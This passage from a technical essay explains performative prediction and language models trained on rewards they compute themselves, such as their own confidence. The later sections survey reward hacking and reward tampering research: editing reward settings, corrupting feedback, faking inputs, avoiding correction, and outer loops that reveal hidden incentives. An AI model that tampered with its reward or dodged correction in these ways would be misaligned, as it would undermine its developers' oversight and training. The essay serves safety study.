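| Best without feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is the worst forecaster of the three, overstating the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. It still has the lowest loss because an extreme forecast pushes the coin further from 50–50, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A self-computed reward creates a very similar opportunity, except that the entire reward can come from becoming predictable.

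### When retraining converges

Retraining settled quickly in the coin example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so whenever three constants satisfy a certain inequality.

The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If it curves sharply, a small change in the data can't move the lowest point far. A loss with $\gamma$ above zero is *strongly convex*. The constant $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Finally, $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to the model:

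$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from retraining on the data from $\theta$. The theorem bounds how far apart two models can be after a round of retraining:

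$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the factor is below 1. Every round then brings any two models closer together, so retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and the factor is 0.2. This matches the sequence above, where the distance from 0.25 shrinks fivefold each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

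Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. Suppose a model predicts a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if $\theta$ is at least one half and 1 if it is below. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and there is no stable point. A navigation app has roughly this problem when it sends everybody down the same clear road, because the traffic then makes that road slow.

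Strong convexity is necessary too. In another counterexample from the paper, the loss is $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so $\gamma$ is zero. The best response is −1 to any positive $\theta$ and 1 to any negative one. Unless it starts at exactly 0, retraining swings between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is.

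Even if retraining converges, it converges to a stable point, which may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two:

$$\|\theta_{\text{PO}} - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

$L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The stable point is therefore a decent substitute for the optimum when feedback is weak and the loss is sharply curved. For the coin, if $\theta$ can range from 0 to 1, $L_z$ is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

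The bound can also be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem in which the stable point is the worst model available. The data are a single point $z = \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. Let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be 1, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.7, and let $\theta$ range from −1 to 1. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.7, so it approaches 0. But the performative risk is $-0.2\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. A developer who starts at $\theta = 1$ has one of the two best models, and every round of retraining makes it worse.

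Miller and colleagues therefore minimise the performative risk directly. They prove that it is convex, so that standard methods can find its lowest point, if $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma/(2\beta)$, half the threshold for retraining, and if a condition they call mixture dominance holds. Roughly, this condition means that averaging two models' parameters must not produce data with a higher loss than a mixture of the two models' data. If the model only shifts or rescales the data linearly, the risk can be convex however strong the feedback is. Their practical method first estimates the distribution map and then minimises the risk that the estimate implies. Minimising the performative risk makes sense for a bank, whose losses are real, but it would be a poor idea for a reward that the model computes itself, for reasons that become clear when that reward is written in the same notation.

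### Self-computed rewards in the same notation

Let the policy's outputs play the part of the data, so that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is $\pi_\theta$, and let the loss be the reward with its sign reversed. Then

$$\text{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_{\theta'}(y)\big]$$

The performative risk is $-J(\theta)$, so the performatively optimal policy is the one with the highest average reward. The gradient of the performative risk, like the gradient of $J$, has one part that comes from how $\theta$ changes the data and one that comes from how $\theta$ changes the loss.

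Retraining fits the model to a fixed batch of data, so it follows the part of the gradient that goes through the loss, which corresponds to the scorer term. A policy gradient with held scores follows the choice term instead, so the theorems about retraining don't apply directly to most reinforcement learning. Retraining settles at a policy if no other scorer would give that policy's outputs a higher average score, while training with held scores settles if no other policy would get a higher average score from the current scorer.

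Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, find a similar omission in training from human feedback. When developers keep retraining the reward model on feedback about the policy's outputs, the policy influences its own future rewards. The full gradient includes a "parameter-steering" term for this influence, but standard training drops it. They show that the policy then produces outputs that exploit the reward model's blind spots, and that feedback on those outputs reinforces the reward model's errors. They restore the term as a regulariser on the policy's influence over the reward model, which prevented this collapse in their experiments, including one with Llama-3.2-1B. With a reward such as self-certainty, the missing term is the scorer term, so simply restoring it would do harm.

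### Every constant answer is stable and optimal

Now let the reward be the output's own probability. Suppose that training can reach any set of probabilities over a finite list of answers. Write $p$ for the policy that produces the outputs and $q$ for the policy that scores them. The average reward is

$$R(p,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,q(y)$$

If $p$ always gives the answer $a$, this reduces to $q(a)$. It can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if $q$ always gives $a$ as well. Retraining therefore returns the same policy, which makes it performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal, because

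$$R(p,p) = \sum_y p(y)^2 \le \max_y p(y) \le 1$$

and both inequalities become equalities only when a single answer has all the probability. Every constant policy ties for the highest possible reward, and no other policy reaches it.

The argument doesn't depend on the question, so a model that always answers 398 to 17 × 24 is exactly as stable and as optimal as one that always gives the correct answer, 408. The two halves of the gradient are equal for this reward, so it makes no difference which one training follows.

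Which constant answer the model settles on depends on its starting policy. The earlier policy, for example, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The scorer that always gives the wrong answer assigns these outputs the highest average score, 0.6. One full round of retraining therefore moves the model to that policy, where its average score is 1 and it stays. Smaller updates lead to the same policy. An exact tie between two answers is also stable in theory, but any slight preference for one of them moves the model away from the tie.

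A real network gives every answer some probability, so it can approach a constant policy without quite reaching it. When all the outputs in a group are the same, GRPO's advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to make a nearly constant policy more varied again.

Other rewards have different resting places:

| Reward | Outputs held fixed, scorer changes | Scorer held fixed, outputs change | Highest average reward |
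|---|---|---|---|
| Own probability | Constant answers and exact ties | Constant answers and exact ties | Constant answers |
| Log-probability | Every policy | Constant answers and exact ties | Constant answers |
| Self-certainty on one token | None, as the score has no ceiling | Every policy | None, as the score has no ceiling |
| Answer key | Every policy | Right answers | Right answers |

In the log-probability row, the result depends on whether training holds the outputs or the scores fixed. Fitting a model to its own fixed outputs by log-probability trains it to imitate itself, and perfect imitation changes nothing. But when the scores are fixed and the outputs change, the same reward drives the policy towards whatever answer it already prefers. The answer key is the only signal in the table with a row where correctness affects the result.

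These results cover a single prompt and a policy that can assign any probabilities to its answers. In a real network, updates on other prompts could move the policy away from a wrong answer before it settles there. The derivation shows that the reward doesn't penalize a policy for always giving the same wrong answer, but experiments are needed to find out how often training ends that way.

### Where the analogy breaks down

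However strongly the forecast influences the coin, the model is still trained on real flips, and $\mu$ comes from the world. Setting $\mu$ to 0 and $\varepsilon$ to 1, well outside the range that Perdomo and colleagues allow, removes the world's influence on how often the coin lands heads. The coin then lands heads exactly as often as the model forecasts. Every $\theta$ is stable, and the performative risk becomes $\frac{1}{4} - \theta^2$. The risk is lowest at $\theta = \frac{1}{2}$ and $\theta = -\frac{1}{2}$, the ends of the range in which the forecasts are valid probabilities. At either end, the model forecasts one side with certainty and is never wrong.

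Performative prediction assumes the optimum is desirable but hard to find, because nobody knows the distribution map in advance. With a purely self-computed reward, the distribution map is the policy itself, which the developer can sample at will. The optimum is therefore fairly easy to approach, but it may be worthless.

The convergence theorem doesn't apply here either. Suppose there are two answers, and the policy gives the first one probability $(1+u)/2$ while the scorer gives it $(1+v)/2$. The average reward under the own-probability rule is then $(1+uv)/2$, so the loss is a straight line in $v$. This is the earlier straight-line counterexample with its sign reversed. Retraining now jumps to the extreme on the same side of zero as its starting point and stays there, rather than swinging between the extremes. It converges, but the endpoint depends on the start, whereas the theorem guarantees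 the same endpoint from every start.

Neural networks are a further obstacle, since their losses are not convex in the parameters at all. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by working with predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is a tangle in the parameters. They assume that the slope of the loss never exceeds some $M$, and that the data respond smoothly to the predictions, as measured by a quantity called the $\chi^2$ divergence. They also need a constant $C$ that limits how much the model can change the relative frequency of different inputs. If the set of possible prediction functions is convex, retraining converges to a unique stable classifier whenever

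$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1$$

Networks usually don't form a convex set. For nonconvex sets, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result under squared error. If the network can approximate the ideal predictor to within an error $\kappa$, and twice the factor above is below 1, retraining ends near the stable point, at a distance that shrinks with $\kappa$. In their simulated credit-scoring task, a small two-layer network converged at the settings for which the theorem predicted it would.

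This is progress for lenders, but it does little for self-computed rewards. The own-probability loss is also linear in the predictions, so $\gamma$ is still zero. The $\chi^2$ divergence is finite only if both distributions allow the same outcomes, and this condition can fail when a policy settles on one answer and stops producing the others.

### Stability under strong feedback

When a model computes its own reward, the feedback is as strong as possible because the model produces all of the data. Recent work on strong feedback is therefore more relevant than the original theorems, which assume that the model affects its data only weakly.

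Since a single stable model may not exist, one approach is to look for a stable mixture of models, with one drawn at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would do better on the combined data that result. In the example in which retraining alternated between 0 and 1, an even mixture of $\theta = 0.49$ and $\theta = 0.50$ is nearly stable. Outcomes of 1 and 0 become equally common, and the mixture's average loss is 0.255, compared with 0.250 for the best single model on the same data.

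*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms with low regret, meaning that they do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, produce stable mixtures of models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs fewer deployments. For a model with $d$ parameters and a convex loss, it comes within $\epsilon$ of stability after about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments, without assuming anything about how the model affects the data. If the loss is strongly convex and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is also stable. The paper cites a proof that above this threshold, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

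Convexity is still necessary. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25. Even a stable mixture may still be bad. For example, with the own-probability reward, a coin toss between a model that always answers 408 and one that always answers 398 is a stable mixture.

### How much comes from outside

Hardt takes a different approach and asks what retraining converges to. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome is a sum of two parts:

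$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = a f^*(X) + b\,h(X)$$

The function $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The function $h$ is the prediction of the model in use. If retraining minimises squared error plus a penalty $\delta$ on the size of the predictions, each round gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

This converges when $b$ lies between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any amount of feedback. With $a = 0.1$, $b = 3$ and $\delta = 6$, the predictions end at $0.025 f^*$. They are far too small, but they rank the videos correctly even though the model has thirty times as much influence as quality. Hardt also proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed size after every round has the same effect for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first model points in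 exactly the opposite direction to $f^*$.

These results are reassuring as long as $a$ is above zero. If $a$ is zero, the penalised version can only shrink the predictions to zero, and the rescaled version returns the model it started with. A purely self-computed reward has no term corresponding to $a f^*$.

Hardt applies the idea to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. Let $\lambda$ be the share of generated text, $P^*$ the distribution of real text and $P_t$ the model after round $t$. Then

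$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*)$$

With 10% real text, the gap to $P^*$ falls to about a tenth after 22 rounds. If the developers keep all the old data and each addition is 10% real text, the gap eventually shrinks like $t^{-0.1}$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. With no real text the model doesn't change, as in the log-probability row of the table. These results assume unlimited data and perfect fitting, and Hardt cites experiments in which repeated training on generated text did degrade models. The results also describe plain imitation. Reinforcement learning selects among the outputs, so a model that trains on its own selections does change.

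*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that does select among its own answers, which it calls self-evolving. A small router decides whether a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B answers each question in a fast mode or a slow one. For every question, the system draws five answers and picks the best, and the router then learns to predict which mode produced it. At the stable point, the average utility was 0.500, compared with 0.483 for a router that chose each mode half the time. But the utility was a fixed formula, correctness minus a small penalty for length. The router shaped its own training data without affecting how the answers were scored, so the result supports training on self-generated data when there is an outside reference.

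Gao and colleagues mainly study statistical error. Each round trains on data that the previous round's errors have distorted, and they prove how the uncertainty accumulates when the loss is smooth and strongly convex. In a simulation with strong feedback, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the inherited error contained the current round's true value only 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the paper's intervals. Intervals based on a single round of training contained the stable point 4% of the time. A developer who judges a feedback loop by its first round can therefore be very confident in a wrong estimate of where training will settle.

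The closest published parallel to the constant-answer result comes from a setting in which the scorer drifts towards the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where people choose their favourites among a model's outputs, the model trains on the chosen ones, and the people's tastes gradually shift towards what the model produces. The paper proves that if all the training data come from the model, training can end with the model producing only one item and users' taste fully aligned to it, and that this can happen with any item. If no two items look alike to the users, any item that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' taste will take over completely.

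They tested this with an image generator and the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant in the same way. With 90% real images in every round, both initial preferences led to roughly equal shares of all ten classes.

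Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data guarantees that training settles at the same endpoint wherever it starts. At the sharpness of choice used in their experiments, the formula allows only about one part in ten billion of the data to be generated, yet 10% caused no trouble in practice. With 67% generated images, they kept four chosen classes above an 8% target for 20 rounds by picking real images that favoured those classes. The theory is therefore useful for understanding why real data helps, but not for estimating how much a developer needs. The users' taste in these experiments was also fairly stable, moving only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, whereas a model that scores itself changes its scorer with every update.

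## When changing the measurement pays

Research on reward tampering concerns when an agent that maximises a reward would gain by changing how that reward is produced. Most of it predates training language models on their own confidence, and it usually assumes an agent that plans ahead. It is still useful here because it provides a way to work out whether changing the scorer would benefit the agent, and several designs meant to remove that benefit.

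### Gaming a reward and tampering with one

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an AI that played a boat-racing game with points for passing checkpoints. Instead of finishing the race, it circled the checkpoints endlessly to collect more points. The scoring worked as the programmers had written it, but it didn't match what they wanted. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in a way that doesn't serve the designer's purpose.

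*Reward tampering* means gaining reward by changing the process that determines it. Anthropic compares it to an employee who hacks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their salary. An older name is *wireheading*, which comes from 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. The rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat.

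Researchers draw the boundary between gaming a reward and tampering with it in different places. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, count wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward tampering to exclude gaming a fixed reward function. The boundary matters in practice because the fixes differ. Africa and Ting point out that a badly specified reward needs a better specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Rewriting the rules would have fixed the boat race, for example, but it wouldn't help against an agent that can edit its own score.

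Scorer shift is a sign of tampering, because a fixed reward gives the same output the same score before and after training, but it doesn't prove tampering. Everitt and colleagues count an influence on the reward function as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the reward to match the task. If a model that grades its own essays becomes a more accurate grader, its scores also shift, but this is the improvement Yuan and colleagues hoped for.

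*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gives a model trained by reinforcement learning write access to the environment that evaluates its answers, so the model can corrupt the evaluator and get high scores for wrong solutions. The paper acknowledges that developers of real coding systems could usually restrict the model's access to the tests. They can't do this when the model computes its own training signal, because training has to change the same parameters that do the scoring.

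### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to analyse tampering. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides.

An *instrumental goal* is something the agent can bring about that raises its reward. Influencing a thing can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If every path from the thing to the reward goes through the agent's decisions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a driver who wants to reach the next town has a reason to clean the fuel gauge but no reason to bend its needle, because the gauge affects the journey only through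 the driver's decisions.

The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible, and in a particular case the effect may be zero.

### Tampering with the reward function

The running example in the paper is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

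The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the settings should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the settings are stored on two tiles inside the grid, and each flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on its tile. They start out wrong, rewarding rocks, and the agent corrects them by visiting the user's tile.

An ordinary agent that maximises its observed reward sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the settings to the reward, bypassing the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The designer wanted the agent to use only the path through those positions.

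Everitt and colleagues develop a solution that they trace to Schmidhuber, which is to judge imagined futures with the reward function the agent has now. At time $k$, the agent's objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the grid. Changing a later setting no longer adds directly to the total, but it can still affect the total indirectly, because the agent will use its later settings to make later decisions. An agent that takes this into account will protect its current settings, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current settings will govern all its future decisions, it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the example, it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

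This design assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions, which Everitt and colleagues call being *private* to the agent. In their example of how privacy can fail, others can see the reward function, so an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also assumes that the reward depends on the state and not on the later settings themselves. If the agent takes its later settings into account, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next.

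### Tampering with the feedback

Developers often train the reward function on human feedback, so an agent can also change the function by influencing the feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat this as tampering with the reward function. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.

A model can influence its own training through feedback without acting so deliberately. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. On matched answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the version without it 79.4% of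 the time, but the reward model preferred the version with it 76.9% of the time. Further training of the language model raised the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

The researchers built in the link between quality and bias, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how often it does. Only part of the effect comes from the corrupted feedback. When Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models without this bias to pick the best of several answers, the share of picked answers mentioning "AI" still rose with the number of candidates, because answers mentioning it were better. But the reward model's preference for the word is still an error, and it learned that error from the policy's outputs without any planning by the policy.

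Everitt and colleagues propose two designs for this problem, both of which give the agent a target it can't influence. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intends and treats feedback only as evidence about it, so faking the evidence wouldn't help. However, the designer has to specify how feedback, including feedback the agent has corrupted, relates to the user's intentions. In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent can learn how users give feedback and predict what they would have said under that policy, but it may then ignore a real correction that they wouldn't have made under it. Neither design rules out undesirable ways of getting information, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

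### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent can steer what it learns about its own reward. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the first answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1, whichever turns out to be the child's goal.

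Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Then the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the learning process *riggable*. Formally, a process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and the condition has to hold from every point in the episode. A stronger condition is that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter. The process is then *uninfluenceable*:

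$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, asking either gives the same odds, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the goal, so the process can be influenced.

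An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour is decided by a coin toss, and who is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the player can swap the rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the player swaps the rewards and tries to lose.

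Riggable processes can produce worse behaviour, in which the agent lowers its reward under every goal. Suppose that asking the mother takes one point off the reward under either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker beat 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of certain loss, while an unriggable process never leads to it.

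They tested the example in a small grid where the father stands nearer than the mother and every step costs 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared an ordinary learning agent with a counterfactual one that uses what the mother would have said:

| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
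|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though the answer is certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because the answer would lower its reward. It scores more than five times as high as the counterfactual agent by its own measure, but it does worse at the actual task.

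Majority voting on a model's own answers fits this framework as a process for learning which answer to reward. If a policy always answers 398 to 17 × 24, the vote will reward 398, and if it always answers 408, the vote will reward 408. The expected reward function depends entirely on the policy, so the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues contrast this with an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence that reward, but it could write the contents of an envelope that will be opened an hour from now. Votes that a frozen copy of the model cast before training are like the first envelope because the trained model can't rig them, although they may still favour 398. The drawback of uninfluenceable targets is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, a process people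 can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view and then walk to the goal area to collect the reward for them.

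One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward can stop as soon as the agent does anything other than the task. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy can reliably do the task, but they concede that it may be impractical. Anyone who could write down the right sequence of actions could program the agent to follow it instead of using a reward.

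Their other solution, from Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent's own model then supplies part of the reward. This can work because the agent trains that model separately to predict what it will observe. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to the camera lens, a good predictive model still has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what the camera will show once the picture is gone. The agent must also have no incentive to change its predictive model, and the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly.

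A confidence reward has the same general form but lacks this protection. If a language model becomes more certain that 17 × 24 is 398, no later observation in training shows that it was wrong. A reward based on a model's own beliefs is therefore acceptable as long as something outside the reward keeps correcting those beliefs.

### The diagram for a self-computed signal

In most of these examples, the agent makes the decisions. For a self-computed signal, it is simpler to treat the training algorithm as the decision-maker and its choice of the new parameters $\theta$ as the decision. The diagram then has a square for $\theta$, an arrow from it to the output $y$, and an arrow from $y$ to a diamond for the reward. When the reward comes from an answer key, this path is the only one that matters.

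When a model computes its own reward signal, its parameters $\theta$ can affect the reward through the scorer as well as through the output. The path through the output corresponds to the choice term of the gradient, and the path through the scorer corresponds to the scorer term. Changing the scorer can therefore raise the reward, but the existence of a path shows only that an effect is possible. For example, when the reward is log-probability, the scorer term averages zero.

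Holding the score resembles the design that judges the future by the current reward function. If $\theta_k$ are the parameters before the update, the algorithm follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\theta_k}(y)\big] \quad\text{rather than}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(y)\big]$$

Inflating the scorer gains nothing in this calculation because it does not account for the next update using a different scorer. In this respect, training is like the agent that plans as though its current settings will last.

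The safety result for that agent doesn't carry over to a self-scoring model. In the grid, the settings affect only the score, so flipping one doesn't move any rocks. A self-scoring model's settings also determine its output, so training that changes the output can change the scorer as a side effect. Holding the score fixed removes the incentive to change the scorer but doesn't prevent this side effect.

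In the grid, an agent that ignores later changes has no reason to seek out the settings tiles or to avoid them, so it flips a setting whenever the shortest route to a diamond crosses one. When a model computes its own training signal, almost any way of earning reward also changes how that signal is computed.

### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

Holding the score also protects only one part of the process. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by understanding its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour at more than chance rates with enough capacity and training, and *hidden*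 if it wouldn't. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it shows the behaviour. An incentive can therefore be present but unnoticed for years until a change to the training algorithm reveals it.

Two simple "unit tests" check whether a learner will make its future targets easier to predict. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so the learner can accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

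In the other, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to consider only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure here because it shows that the agent is responding to an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

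With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this loop, the learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The inner training still ignored the future, but the outer loop copied cooperators because they scored higher when it compared learners.

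One reason is that the outer loop judges results over a longer period. But failures occurred even when it replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the benefit when the outer loop scores it. They found a similar effect in Q-learning with no outer loop, where 10 of 30 runs from specially chosen starting conditions ended up mostly cooperating.

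Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and replacement at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where users' interests and loyalty changed in response to the articles. The copies of the environment diverged, so behaviour that suited one might not suit another. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and above 60% accuracy it also changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built these feedback effects into the simulation, so the results are little evidence of how large the effects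 are on a real news site. They do show that an outer loop can make the effects larger without changing the performance measure.

Developers of language models also run outer loops, often by hand, when they try several learning rates, save checkpoints and keep the best one. If they keep the checkpoint with the highest self-computed reward, they can select for scorer shift even when no gradient step optimizes for it.

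Suppose a developer trains eight copies of a model on an unrelated task, each with different settings, and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty on two-way questions answered in one token. None of the copies was trained to be more self-certain, but a more certain copy scores higher whether or not its answers are right, so the developer keeps the copy whose confidence happened to rise most. The correlation that Krueger and colleagues describe is built in here, because the parameters being compared are also used to compute the scores.

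Picking one checkpoint at the end applies much weaker selection than population-based training, which copies the best-scoring runs and continues training them. The risk should grow with the number of candidates and the number of selection rounds. A rough counterpart of context swapping would be to score each run's outputs with another run's parameters, so that a run whose parameters give inflated scores raises another run's score instead of its own. But runs that start from the same model may become overconfident in the same wrong answers, and swapping scorers wouldn't reveal that. If labels are available, choosing checkpoints using a small labelled set is simpler and safer.

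### Drift, pressure and intent

The claim that a model is "gaming its own reward" could mean that its scores drift, that training favours the drift, or that the model intends it. These claims need quite different evidence.

Drift is the easiest to establish, because scoring the same outputs with the old and new parameters requires no labels. But the comparison doesn't show what caused the drift, since training on true answers can also raise self-certainty.

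To show that training favours the drift, an experiment has to change the incentive and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible. Africa and Ting do this for self-assigned grades by comparing models whose grades determine their reward with models whose grades don't. The unit tests use the same approach for training algorithms. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives further evidence from four "vulnerability games" in which models often learned to exploit the flaw, including one on reward tampering and one on self-evaluation. The gradient of the scorer term can also show that training favours inflation, but not how much of the drift in a real run comes from that term.

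Intent is much harder to show, and there is a serious argument against expecting it by default. In a policy gradient, the reward scales each update, and the model needn't receive it as an input or represent it at all. A model rewarded for correct sums becomes more likely to do whatever produced them, but it doesn't automatically acquire the goal of getting reward. Training also can't directly reinforce a tampering strategy that the model never tries.

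For this reason, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objects to the common analogy between AIs trained on reward and the people in Hanoi who farmed rats when the government paid for rat tails in 1902. Turner points out that those people already wanted money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is simply updated by it. Asked whether experiments on reward hacking show a model optimising for reward, he answered "Kinda, but not in the way I'm talking about".

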